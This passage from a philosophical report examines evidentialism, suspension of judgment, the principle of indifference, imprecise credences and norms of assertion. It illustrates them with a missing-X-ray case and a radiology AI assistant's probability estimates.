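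Feldman and Conee reply by distinguishing kinds of "ought". In a case they take from John Heil, Sally has fairly good evidence that her husband is having an affair. If she believed it, she would behave in ways that led to divorce, and she would be better off if the marriage lasted. So she prudentially ought not to believe it, although the belief fits her evidence. They treat James's case the same way. Perhaps some evidence about God is available only to people who already believe. They don't advise against adopting the belief to get that evidence, but they say it would be unjustified when adopted.

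That reply saves the premise by narrowing it, so that a person with no evidence might still sometimes do better, all things considered, to believe. But few of the questions in this report meet James's conditions. Sending the scan again would settle the doctor's question on intellectual grounds. Nothing can settle today how a coin will land tomorrow, but believing "heads" does not seem momentous.

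A doctor in an emergency may have to act before the evidence arrives, but acting doesn't require belief. Clifford himself wrote that we often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify belief. A surgeon can operate because there is a 30% chance of internal bleeding, without believing that the patient is bleeding. James's argument works best where believing something helps make it true, as when a sick person's confidence in recovery helps them recover.

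Practical stakes pose a more recent challenge to evidentialism. Suppose a radiologist has strong but imperfect evidence that a scan is normal. That may be enough to act on when filing the scan for a teaching collection, but not when a mistake would send home a patient with a dangerous clot. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath argue that if you know something, it is warranted enough to be a reason for action. If so, it seems the radiologist knows the scan is normal in the first situation but not in the second, even though the evidence is the same. Pragmatic encroachment is the view that stakes can affect knowledge in this way, and many of its defenders also apply it to justified belief.

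Evidentialists have several ways to resist. McGrath, in *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, examines the reply that the radiologist knows the scan is normal in both situations, but in the dangerous one something defeats this knowledge as a reason for acting. *Evidentialism and Pragmatic Constraints on Outright Belief* argues that outright belief requires enough confidence to act on in the circumstances. An evidentialist can then say that the evidence fixes how confident the radiologist should be, while the stakes affect whether that much confidence amounts to belief. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, propose that the same evidence sometimes permits either belief or suspension. Practical considerations can then decide between the two without changing what the evidence justifies.

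This dispute is about how much evidence is enough, so it hardly affects a person who has none. High stakes make belief harder to justify and can't supply missing support. Low stakes could matter more, because if a belief needed very little support when nothing depended on it, a 70% base rate might justify believing that an unseen scan is normal.

Reliabilists reject the first premise more directly. They hold, roughly, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, and such a process need not involve evidence. Laurence BonJour describes a clairvoyant who believes, through clairvoyance, that the President is in New York City. The power is real, but the clairvoyant has no evidence of having it and no other evidence about the President. Feldman and Conee agree with BonJour that the belief is not justified, since the clairvoyant has no reason to hold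 it. They note that most reliabilists have tried to adjust their theory to agree. Ordinary eyesight is different because our visual experiences are evidence, and we have long confirmation that they are usually accurate.

A record of past successes would improve the clairvoyant's position, but only because the record would be evidence. The text-only model that beat radiologists on X-ray questions also had evidence, because the wording of the questions carried information about the answers.

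### When silence is evidence

The premise that an absence of evidence supports neither side is false on one natural reading. People often say there is "no evidence" of something when they have looked for it and found nothing, and finding nothing can be evidence against it.

Suppose 30% of the patients a hospital scans have a nodule, a small lump in the lung. Radiologists leave a nodule out of their report 10% of the time, and they never report one that isn't there. A doctor receives a report that doesn't mention a nodule. Out of 1,000 patients, 300 have a nodule, and 30 of their reports don't mention it. The reports on the other 700 patients don't mention one either. So 30 of the 730 reports that mention no nodule belong to patients who have one, and the probability that the doctor's patient has a nodule drops from 0.30 to about 0.04.

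Now suppose the report never arrives because its upload failed, and that 2% of uploads fail whatever the scan shows. The failures affect 6 of the 300 patients with a nodule and 14 of the 700 without one. Six of those 20 patients have a nodule, so the probability of a nodule is still 30% when the upload fails.

Both doctors could say "I have no report of a nodule", but the strength of that evidence depends on how much likelier the omission would be without a nodule than with one. If radiologists left out half of all nodules, a report that doesn't mention one would lower the probability of a nodule from 0.30 to only 0.18. If they left out 90%, the probability would be 0.28, and if they never mentioned nodules, it would stay at 0.30. A full lung report that mentions no nodule is therefore much better evidence that there isn't one than a note from someone asked only to look for a broken rib.

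The same goes for other documents. If a long, detailed lease doesn't mention a parking fee, there probably isn't one, because the landlord would have wanted it in writing. A tenant can infer almost nothing about parking from a two-line email confirming the rent.

The premise is sound if "absence of evidence" means having no information that changes the probability, as after the failed upload. But a thorough report that doesn't mention a nodule does change the probability. If a 4% chance of a nodule is low enough for disbelief, the doctor should believe there isn't one, and suspending judgment would ignore the evidence from the report.

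Even on the strict reading, Feldman and Conee's principle is about all the evidence a person has, including what they knew beforehand. If the doctor had asked whether the patient in the missing X-ray has a heart, nobody would suspend judgment because the upload failed. An input with no relevant evidence doesn't change which attitude the reader's background knowledge supports.

Often that knowledge favors one answer without settling the question, as when 70% of scans are normal. *Inquiry and Permissible Suspension* (Simion, 2024) distinguishes suspending belief, which is permissible whenever the evidence is too weak to justify believing, from complete neutrality, which requires equally weighty evidence on each side. So after the failed upload, the doctor can suspend belief about whether the scan is normal and still think it probably is.

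A base rate much higher than 70% may not be enough for belief either. In *Suspending is Believing*, Raleigh gives the example of a lottery ticket owner who may be almost certain that the ticket will lose, yet can still reasonably suspend judgment on whether it will.

### What suspending judgment involves

According to the last premise, if neither belief nor disbelief fits, then suspension does. That would be trivial if suspending judgment just meant having no belief either way. Jane Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, argues that it means more. Cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they hadn't suspended judgment about it. An agnostic, in contrast, has a roughly neutral opinion on whether God exists.

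Suspending judgment takes more than thinking about a question and having no belief about the answer. Friedman imagines two readers considering whether her mother was a juror in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. The first quickly sees that she has no relevant evidence and suspends judgment. The second starts going over what he knows about Friedman, but a plumber calls him away and he forgets the question. Neither has a belief about the trial, but only the first has suspended judgment.

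Deliberately avoiding belief isn't enough for suspending judgment either. Someone who is afraid of spiders may avoid forming any belief about how well spiders see because they can't bear to think about the subject, and so take no stance on the question at all. Friedman concludes that suspension is itself an attitude, one that expresses or consists in being undecided.

This leaves a gap in the evidentialist argument. If my evidence is poor, I shouldn't believe either answer, but I can meet that requirement without suspending judgment, by having no attitude at all. In a passage McGrath quotes, Friedman asks about suspension, "Should I do this other thing, too?" Her answer depends on what suspension is for.

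Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, argues that we believe propositions but suspend judgment on questions. Part of the argument is grammatical. We can say that Sam believes that grass is green, or that Sam suspends judgment about whether grass is green, but not that Sam "suspends judgment that grass is green". Friedman also argues that suspending judgment can't require an attitude to every possible answer. Someone who has never heard of sulfur can't consider the proposition that the Earth's core is made of sulfur, but can still suspend judgment about what the core is made of.

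Friedman also ties suspension to inquiry. Someone who suspends judgment on a question has at least a mild interest in the answer. Suspension resembles curiosity, which can last a lifetime without leading to any research. A person who neither believes an answer nor suspends judgment is in what Friedman calls the "null state". Keeping a question in mind takes effort, and there seems to be little reason to make that effort for a question one doesn't care about. On this account, lack of evidence rules out belief, but we have a reason to suspend judgment only if we also have some interest in the question.

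McGrath tests this with a case in which someone must judge whether an employee should be fired. The person knows better evidence will arrive next week and worries about jumping to a conclusion before then. Suppose they could make themselves lose all curiosity until the evidence came. McGrath thinks they would still be suspending judgment. Friedman says they would have returned to the null state, but admits that intuition alone can't decide the matter.

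### Rival accounts

According to Raleigh, to suspend judgment on a question, a person must believe that they can't yet tell what the answer is, and must have no belief either way for that reason. Raleigh's main argument is that whether suspension is rational depends on the evidence. Strong evidence on a question can make it irrational to go on suspending judgment, whereas strong evidence that a friend's plane has crashed doesn't make it irrational to hope that the friend is alive, because hoping doesn't commit anyone to a view of how things are. Raleigh thinks we can explain this difference only if suspension does include such a commitment, namely that one can't yet tell.

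This account makes the last premise easy to defend. A doctor who considers the missing scan and finds nothing that settles what it shows has excellent evidence for "I can't yet tell". One drawback, which Raleigh accepts, is that nobody could suspend judgment on everything, because suspending always involves at least one belief. The account also implies, plausibly in Raleigh's view, that dogs and toddlers can't be agnostic, because they presumably have no views about their own evidence.

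Wagner (2024), in *Committing to Indecision*, argues that people use "suspending judgment" for several different things. Uriah, an amateur astronomer reading about what happened before the Big Bang, is merely undecided, because none of the theories has convinced him yet. Agnes, a physicist in her late seventies, has worked on the same question for decades and concluded that science will never answer it. She has committed herself to her indecision and closed the inquiry. Jane, a juror, has heard one of four witnesses and is inclined to think the defendant guilty, but she suspends judgment to keep the inquiry open until she has heard the others. Wagner counts Agnes and Jane as suspending judgment, but not Uriah.

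Agnes is a problem for any account on which suspending judgment requires active inquiry. Friedman's account doesn't require it, so Agnes can count as suspending judgment if she still cares what the answer is. The two accounts differ most on Uriah. Friedman now holds that anyone who wonders about a question is already suspending judgment on it, though in 2013 she thought that a person interrupted while wondering was not yet doing so.

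The accounts agree that never having encountered a question is not the same as suspending judgment about it. Wagner imagines Satsuki, who knows that Saturn has moons but has never thought about how many. She would be undecided if the question came up, but she isn't undecided now. Friedman and Raleigh likewise distinguish having a neutral opinion from having no opinion. They add that people usually reach suspension by considering a question, but that brain surgery could in principle produce the same state.

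Feldman and Conee's principle has no such restriction, because it covers claims a person has never considered. Combined with their view that people ought to have the attitudes that fit their evidence, it seems to require each of us to suspend judgment on countless questions we will never think of. We can avoid this by concluding only that someone with no evidence on a question ought not to believe any answer to it, and that if they consider the question and form an attitude to it, they ought to suspend judgment.

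### No evidence and balanced evidence

Feldman and Conee treat the question of whether the number of ducks is even or odd as a case of equally balanced evidence, though nobody has any evidence for either answer. It is debatable whether having no evidence calls for the same attitude as having strong evidence on both sides. Simion's condition for neutrality is equally weighty evidence for and against, which the duck case meets only if having no evidence on either side counts as having balanced evidence.

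The X-ray case suggests that having no evidence and having balanced evidence can call for the same attitude. The probability that the scan is normal is 0.70 both after a failed upload and after two equally reliable reports that cancel out. If a new independent report of the same quality then diagnoses pneumonia, the probability falls to 0.37 in both cases. So the doctor should be equally confident either way. But after a failed upload the doctor needs the file sent again, whereas after two conflicting reports the doctor needs another opinion or an explanation of why the radiologists disagreed.

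Here the hospital's records supply a starting probability. McGrath describes a student with much less to go on. On the first day of class, the student opens a neuroscience textbook and reads a question about the role of certain neurotransmitters in depression. The student knows none of the evidence and can see that the answer takes a whole chapter, so it might feel silly to have any degree of confidence in any answer. McGrath suggests that the student could suspend "opinion" altogether and hold no view about how likely each answer is.

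McGrath distinguishes suspending judgment, which means putting it off until later or until conditions improve, from agnosticism, which means having a middling degree of confidence. The student suspends judgment without being agnostic. The reverse can happen when someone reads the only surviving record of whether a political leader ordered a prisoner's torture, minutes before an official comes to destroy it. The record makes it about 50% likely that the leader did. The reader should be agnostic, but has a reason not to put off judgment, because the evidence will never be better.

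If McGrath is right, balanced evidence calls for middling confidence, while having no evidence may call for no degree of confidence at all. One objection is that the student would accept some bets on the answer and refuse others, which seems to reveal a degree of confidence. McGrath replies that the student's readiness to bet may show only the confidence they would form if they had to, rather than confidence they already have.

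## Can a probability express having no evidence?

Many probability theorists would disagree with McGrath's claim that the student can have no view about how likely each answer is. They think a rational person has a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, in every claim they consider. On this view, having no evidence just means having a particular credence, usually 0.5 for a yes-or-no question.

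Giving every possible answer an equal probability works fairly well when a question has a short, fixed list of answers. When there are several ways to divide up the possibilities, different divisions give contradictory probabilities. Even where the method works, a single probability doesn't show whether it is based on a great deal of evidence or none.

### The principle of indifference

The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference in 1921. Suppose a question has n possible answers, exactly one is correct, and you have no reason to favor any of them. Under this principle, you assign each answer a probability of 1/n. For example, each face of an unfamiliar six-sided die gets 1/6.

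In *Justifying the principle of indifference*, Williamson (2018) distinguishes three versions of the principle. The weakest applies only to someone with no evidence at all, and the strongest requires equal probabilities whenever the evidence allows them. Even the strongest doesn't require the radiology assistant to replace 70% with 50% after a failed upload, because the hospital's records rule out equal probabilities. An assistant without any records would give "normal" and "abnormal" 50% each.

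The simplest argument for the principle is that you shouldn't be more confident in one answer than another without a reason. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, considers this almost a platitude. He also describes a more formal argument by the physicist Edwin Jaynes. If you know nothing that distinguishes the faces of a die, you would be in the same position if somebody secretly swapped the 2 and the 5. So those two faces must have the same probability, and so must every other pair. The six probabilities add up to 1, so each is 1/6.

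Another argument uses the Brier score, the measure of accuracy from Aggarwal's stock test. Let p be the probability you give to "yes", and count the outcome as 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The penalty for a single forecast is

(p − outcome)²,

which is (1 − p)² when the answer is yes and p² when it is no. It ranges from 0 for being certain and right to 1 for being certain and wrong.

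Suppose you give a probability p that a scan is normal, and the penalty is (1 − p)² if it is normal and p² if it isn't. At p = 0.7, these penalties are 0.09 and 0.49. Lowering p reduces the second but increases the first, so the larger penalty is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 0.5. The penalty is then 0.25 whether or not the scan is normal, and any other forecast risks a larger one. Williamson proves a similar result for a logarithmic penalty, showing that equal probabilities minimize the worst expected loss when the evidence allows them.

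These results depend on prioritizing the worst case and on how bad each error is. Babic connects the choice of probabilities to how bad it is to be wrong in one direction relative to the other. Suppose an assistant with no records counts misplaced confidence in "normal" as four times as bad as misplaced confidence in "abnormal". If p is the probability it gives to "normal", the penalty is (1 − p)² when "normal" is correct and 4p² when "abnormal" is correct. These are equal when p is 1/3, so the assistant would report 33% instead of 50%, although it has no more evidence.

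Williamson concludes that evidence can't require the principle of indifference. When there is none, no probability conflicts with the evidence, so an evidentialist has no grounds to call 0.9 irrational. Williamson therefore defends equal probabilities as a practical way to limit losses. Evidentialists could answer that 0.9 doesn't fit an absence of evidence, just as Feldman and Conee say that believing the number of ducks is even doesn't fit having no evidence about the number. Williamson's point still matters because a listener may think "50%" is based on evidence when it was chosen to limit losses.

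Equal probabilities can also prevent learning. Two coin tosses have four possible sequences, HH, HT, TH and TT. If each has a probability of 1/4 and the first toss lands heads, HH and HT remain equally likely, so the chance of heads on the second toss is still 1/2. The same calculation for a thousand tosses gives 1/2 for the last toss even after 999 heads in a row. Richard Pettigrew had defended indifference with an argument from extreme caution. In *Learning is a Risky Business*, Myrvold (2017) objected that the resulting credences make learning from experience impossible. In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew (2022) now holds that rationality permits such credences but doesn't require them.

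If we treat all possible biases of the coin as equally likely, instead of all sequences, then a run of heads does raise the probability of heads on the next toss. But both choices apply the principle of indifference, and they give different probabilities.

### The cube factory

Answering "50%" to every yes-or-no question quickly leads to a contradiction. A University of Pittsburgh course on paradoxes gives the example of an unknown color. If red, black and blue each get a probability of 1/2, the total is 3/2, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities can't add up to more than 1.

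Listing the possibilities first helps only if there is one right list. In an example of Keynes's that Norton retells, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. The principle of indifference gives France a probability of 1/3, but it gives France 1/2 if we list the possibilities as France and the British Isles. Choosing the most detailed list doesn't always solve this, because a continuous quantity has no most detailed list.

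The best-known example is in van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and we want the probability that the next cube has sides shorter than 1 cm. If we know nothing else about the factory and so treat every size as equally likely, the answer depends on how we measure size.

| Measure of size | Possible range | Value for a cube with 1 cm sides | Probability of a smaller cube |
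|---|---|---|---|
| Side length | 0–2 cm | 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0–4 cm² | 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0–8 cm³ | 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

A cube has sides shorter than 1 cm exactly when its faces are smaller than 1 cm² and its volume is below 1 cm³. Yet the principle of indifference can give this one event three different probabilities, depending on whether it is applied to side length, face area or volume. Schwarz writes in *Simplicity and indifference* that the principle gives equal probabilities to possibilities that are similar in some respect, and that the hard part is to explain which respect counts.

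Side length may be more basic than volume, but in a problem about wine and water that Norton adapts from Richard von Mises, neither of the two relevant ratios is more basic than the other. A glass contains between half as much water as wine and twice as much. If every ratio of water to wine from 1/2 to 2 is equally likely, the probability that there is more water than wine is 2/3. But the ratio of wine to water also lies between 1/2 and 2, and if all its values are equally likely, the probability that there is more water than wine is 1/3.

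### Jaynes's reply

Jaynes argued that such problems often have a single answer, which we can find by examining what the problem leaves unspecified. The wine problem distinguishes the two liquids only by name, so the answer should stay the same if we swap them. Then "more water than wine" must be as likely as "more wine than water", and each has a probability of 1/2. A uniform distribution over either ratio fails this test. One distribution that passes has a probability density proportional to 1/x, where x is the ratio.

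For the cubes, if the answer shouldn't depend on the unit of length, the density for side length is again proportional to 1 divided by the length. If a factory makes cubes with sides of 0.5–2 cm, the probability that a side is shorter than 1 cm is then 1/2, whether we start from length, area or volume. But van Fraassen's factory has no minimum size, and 1 divided by the length grows so fast near zero that the total probability would be infinite, when it must be 1.

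Jaynes showcased his method with a problem that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed in the 19th century. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on how we pick the chord. Because the problem doesn't specify the circle's size or position, Jaynes required an answer that is the same for every size and position, and arrived at 1/2. He also reported that an experiment confirmed it. But Drory (2015) showed that all three answers can satisfy the same symmetries, depending on the process we imagine generating the chords, and the symmetries don't determine which process to assume.

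Norton also objects to an argument by Jaynes, who imagined two people measuring the same unknown time in different units. Jaynes argued that because both are completely ignorant, they must assign probabilities in the same way. But Norton points out that if one uses minutes and the other seconds, they both know that one number will be 60 times the other. Their situations differ, so this symmetry is less secure than the one between wine and water.

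Jaynes also used the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most spread-out probabilities consistent with what we know. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and it is highest when they are all equal. If the radiology assistant knows only that 70% of scans are normal and that the rest show pneumonia, a fracture or a tumor, each of those three gets 10%. This seems a sensible way to combine a known base rate with ignorance about everything else.

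The result still depends on the list of possibilities. If the assistant's software distinguishes bacterial from viral pneumonia, each of the four categories of abnormal scan gets 7.5%, and the probability of pneumonia rises from 10% to 15% without any new information about patients. In Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard even to list the possibilities for the next object, let alone give the probability that it will be toothpaste. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), Williamson replies that the choice of a language encodes some of our evidence. That may be true of medical categories, which doctors devised for good reasons, but then somebody who uses those categories isn't completely ignorant.

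Norton concludes that, in general, we can properly assign equal probabilities only if we already know enough to identify the right list of possibilities. He thinks the principle of indifference is sound, and that the mistake is to assume that ignorance must be expressed as a probability. In complete ignorance, he argues, we should have the same degree of belief in "France", in "Ireland" and in "France or Ireland". These degrees can't be probabilities, because the third would have to equal the sum of the first two. The drawback of Norton's proposal is that his "ignorance degree" isn't a number, so nobody can use it to calculate an expected loss.

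### Two coins at 50%

Suppose you have tossed one coin a thousand times and it landed heads 500 times. You have never seen a second coin before, and it might be heavily biased in either direction. Your credence in heads on the next toss of either coin should presumably be 0.5, but for very different reasons.

Keynes used "weight" to mean the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability, as distinct from which way that evidence points. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but in either case, he wrote, we have "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion".

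Defenders of single probabilities reply that the weight of evidence shows in how much a probability changes when new evidence arrives. If all biases of the unseen coin are treated as equally likely, the probability of heads on the next toss after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Ten heads in a row would raise it from 0.5 to 11/12, or 0.92. Ten more heads from the familiar coin would raise its probability only from 0.5 to 511/1,012, or 0.505. A credence with a lot of evidence behind it is resilient, meaning that new evidence hardly changes it.

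This captures much of what Keynes had in mind, but it gives no reason to prefer betting on one coin over the other, as many people do. In a problem by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities justifies both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires blue to be more likely than red. The preferences may be mistakes, or people may suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn. But perhaps it is reasonable to avoid betting on a proportion one knows nothing about.

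### Sets of probabilities

An imprecise credence is a set of probabilities for a claim instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. Every member gives the familiar coin a probability of about 0.5 of landing heads, while their probabilities for the unseen coin cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thinks even a perfect reasoner, who could have exact credences, should have imprecise ones, because "they are the proper response to unspecific evidence". A credence of exactly 0.5 in heads for the unseen coin commits a person to a definite view about how the coin would behave over many tosses, and nothing in the evidence supports that view.

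Imprecise credences also fit suspending judgment better than precise ones do. Someone with a precise credence in a claim must find at least one side of any bet on it acceptable, because if one side has a negative expected value, the other has a positive one. Someone whose credence covers the whole range from 0 to 1 can turn down both sides. In the cube factory, a set containing every possible distribution treats length, area and volume alike, and the probability it gives the small cube covers the whole range from 0 to 1. This avoids the contradiction but doesn't tell us how likely the small cube is.

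However, the width of the range isn't a reliable measure of weight. If one trustworthy witness tells you that a coin favors heads and an equally trustworthy one says it favors tails, your credence may cover a wide range even though you have evidence on both sides.

Imprecise credences also create a difficulty with betting. Elga imagines someone offering you two bets in a row on the same event. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, one bet wins $15 if the unseen coin lands tails and loses $10 if it lands heads, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if your credence in tails spans the whole range from 0 to 1, each bet's expected value ranges from −$10 to $15, so turning both down seems permissible. Elga concluded that credences should be precise. Later writers showed that some decision rules for imprecise credences forbid turning both down.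 Elga acknowledged this, but these rules have odd consequences elsewhere.

### White's coin puzzle

Roger White's objection concerns what happens when someone with an imprecise credence learns something. Suppose you know nothing about whether a claim X is true. A friend who does know paints over both sides of a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. The friend then writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side, and the other on the tails side. The coin is tossed and lands with "X" facing up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

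Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 0.5, because you knew the coin was fair. Now that "X" is showing, the coin landed heads if and only if X is true, so your credence in heads must match your credence in X. If your credence in X covers the whole range from 0 to 1, your credence in heads now does too. The same would have happened if the coin had landed with "not X" facing up. Philosophers call this widening dilation.

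White finds it absurd that reading a claim you know nothing about should make you lose a well-founded opinion about a fair coin. You also knew in advance that you would lose it. Under van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, your present credence should match the one you expect to have later, so it seems you should have had no definite view of the coin from the start. With a precise credence of 0.5 in X, you would have stayed at 0.5 throughout.

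Defenders reply that the toss is relevant. A committee member who gives X a probability of 0.9 gives heads 0.9 on seeing "X" and 0.1 on seeing "not X". Only a member with exactly 0.5 learns nothing about heads. The two outcomes produce the same range, but they move each member in opposite directions, so they leave you in different states of mind. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that this doesn't rescue Joyce's account, and that its supporters must either give a compelling reason to reject the Reflection Principle or accept precise credences in White's case. Eva and Stern, however, show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that evidence can make people less opinionated under a much broader class of theories, so dilation isn't unique to imprecise credences.

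The defenders' reply makes dilation understandable, but some of the strangeness remains. Normally, looking at free information before deciding can't hurt on average, but in White's case, someone who wants to bet on heads seems to have a reason not to look.

### Learning from a range of 0 to 1

A maximally imprecise credence also resists evidence that plainly ought to change it. Suppose the radiology assistant has no records, so its credence that a scan is normal covers everything from 0 to 1. Then a scan arrives with the kind of shadow that appears in 60% of abnormal scans and 5% of normal ones. A committee member who starts at probability p that the scan is normal moves to

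0.05p / (0.05p + 0.6(1 − p)).

A member who starts at 0.70 drops to 0.16, as in the original example. But one who starts at 0.99 drops only to 0.89, and one who starts at 0.999 drops only to 0.99. Whatever the new probability, some starting value leads to it, so the range is still 0 to 1. More scans wouldn't narrow it. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

The most direct reply is to start with a range that excludes the extremes. If the range had started at 0.1 to 0.9, the shadow would have moved it to about 0.01 to 0.43. The statistician Peter Walley accepts that a range from 0 to 1 is useless for practical problems and recommends ranges close to it instead. Susanna Rinard argues that a range from 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief. Others would change the rule for learning so that the committee expels members who gave the evidence an extremely low probability.

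These repairs work mathematically, but they weaken Joyce's original argument. If nothing in the evidence supports 0.5, nothing in it supports limits of 0.1 and 0.9 either. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* presents this as a dilemma, because the available ways to avoid inertia seem to conflict with evidentialism. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that inertia is a general problem for views that admit every probability compatible with the evidence. Bradley, however, finds that some imprecise models do better overall than single probabilities. He compares theories by whether their credences are coherent, can learn from evidence and are unaffected by irrelevant changes in how the situation is described.

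Neither a single probability nor an imprecise credence can start from complete ignorance and learn without adding something the evidence doesn't supply. A single probability requires a choice of what to be indifferent over, while an imprecise credence requires limits on its range of probabilities. Single probabilities are also easier to score, which helps when training a forecaster. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) relies on a theorem that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. Under a strictly proper rule, such as the Brier score for single probabilities, forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting their real credences.

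### What a bare "50%" leaves out

A doctor who reads an AI assistant's estimate of "a 50% chance that this scan is normal" can't tell whether it is based on thousands of similar scans, half of which were normal, on two strong reports that canceled out, or on no evidence at all. The Brier score doesn't distinguish these cases either, since it depends only on the probability and the outcome. When models in Aggarwal's stock test gave probabilities near 50%, a client could not have told from the number alone whether the models had found anything in the data.

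A range might help, but it is ambiguous too. *Should you go with your best guess?* separates two uses of a range such as 35–45%. It may report a lack of confidence in an estimate of 40%, or it may describe the belief itself. A listener usually learns more from the grounds for an estimate, such as "70%, based on 10,000 earlier scans". Ten more scans, all abnormal, would barely change that figure, but they would cut it to 35% if it were based on only ten earlier scans.

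The 70% has a much better claim to be reported than 50%, because it rests on evidence. If the proportion of normal scans is q and the assistant always says p, its expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The last term is zero only when p equals q. If q is 0.70, saying 70% every time gives an expected score of 0.21, while saying 50% gives 0.25, which is worse. Saying 50% protects against a worst case, but the records make that case less likely.

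The base rate is the right number, though, only if the missing scan resembles a random draw from the records. Suppose abnormal scans tend to come with extra images, so that 4% of their uploads fail, compared with 1% for normal scans. Out of 1,000 scans, 12 of the 300 abnormal ones and 7 of the 700 normal ones would fail to arrive, so only 37% of the missing scans would be normal. The assistant should also use a narrower base rate when the prompt supports one. If the doctor mentions working in the emergency department, where 40% of scans are normal, the assistant should start from 40%.

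Narrowing the group too far leaves too few cases for a reliable rate. The records may include thousands of emergency scans but only three from 43-year-old emergency patients with a cough. Choosing the group therefore takes judgment, and a doctor can check that judgment only if the assistant names the group along with the percentage.

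## What may a speaker assert without evidence?

Being confident of something doesn't always entitle a person to say it. In a lottery with 2,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.95% chance of losing. Yet telling a ticket holder "Your ticket lost" before anyone has announced the result sounds wrong, while "Your ticket almost certainly lost" sounds fine. Philosophers explain such differences with norms of assertion. An assertion is a speech act that presents a claim as true, and a norm of assertion is a rule about what a speaker needs in order to assert a claim, such as knowledge or belief that it is true.

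Philosophers devised these norms for people, and whether they apply to machines is a separate question. So suppose a human radiologist, not an AI assistant, receives the doctor's message about the missing X-ray. She can see that no image came with it, and she knows 70% of the scans doctors send her are normal. The proposed norms disagree about whether she may say that this scan is normal, but they agree about almost everything else she might say.

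### The case for knowledge

The most widely discussed proposal comes from Timothy Williamson (not the Williamson who defends equal probabilities as a way to limit losses). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* gives his rule as "One must: assert that p only if one knows that p". He thinks this rule partly defines assertion, much as the rules of chess define chess. Asserting something without knowing it is like giving an order without the authority to do so.

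Much of the evidence for the view that speakers are supposed to know what they assert is that it explains how people respond to each other. If a colleague tells you that the clinic closes at four, you can ask "How do you know?", although the colleague never mentioned knowing anything. "I never said I knew" would be a very strange answer. If the colleague says "Well, I think it does", you will take that as a retreat to a weaker claim. And people who can't answer "Is the clinic open?" usually say "I don't know", even though the question was about the clinic, not them.

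The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do", a puzzle now called Moore's paradox. The sentence doesn't contradict itself, since dogs could bark without my knowing it, and somebody else could say the same about me without sounding odd. The knowledge norm could explain this. Under the norm, I can properly assert the whole sentence only if I know both halves of it. But if I know that dogs bark, the second half is false, so I can't know it.

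"The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" is absurd only if the speaker asserts both halves. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models handle such sentences, describes a pupil whose teacher tells her to read a worksheet aloud and add a comment. She can sensibly say the sentence because she is reading the first half from the worksheet, not asserting it.

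The remaining standard argument for the knowledge norm comes from lotteries. Many people think you shouldn't say "Your ticket lost" based on the odds alone, and many also think you don't know that it lost. Hinchman (2013) observes in *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge* that lottery claims and Moore's paradox both appear to support the knowledge norm. A rule that let people assert anything above some level of probability would have trouble with lotteries, because for any level short of certainty, a ticket's chance of losing would exceed it in a large enough lottery.

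The puzzle is that people properly assert things that may be less probable than a lottery ticket's losing. Someone can properly say "My car is in the driveway," even though thieves sometimes steal cars. McKinnon (2013), in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Irrelevant Alternatives*, argues that Timothy Williamson's analysis of lotteries has several problems, and that we can better explain why the car claim is proper and the lottery claim is not by asking which alternative possibilities are relevant. On either account, the radiologist would struggle to justify saying that the scan is normal, because the probability that it is normal is only 70%, compared with 99.95% that the ticket would lose.

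### Truth, belief and reasonable belief

Critics usually complain that the knowledge norm is too strict. Suppose you read the time off a station clock that had always been right and tell a stranger it is ten past three, but the clock stopped an hour ago. You didn't know the time, so you broke the rule, but it is hard to see what you did wrong. Defenders answer that you had an excuse, because you reasonably thought you knew, and that people need excuses only when they have broken a rule. Critics find this too convenient, since it makes the assertion proper in one sense and improper in another.

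Matthew Weiner proposes that speakers need only say what is true. His main evidence is predictions and reconstructions of the past. For example, a coach can say "We'll win tonight" without knowing it, and nobody objects. To deal with lotteries and Moore's paradox, Weiner relies on Paul Grice's theory of conversation, in which hearers assume that speakers are trying to be helpful and work out what they must mean. Suppose I tell you that your lottery ticket lost. We both know the odds, so you might reason that there would be little point in my saying this unless I had heard the result, and conclude that I have. If I haven't, I have misled you, even though your ticket did lose.

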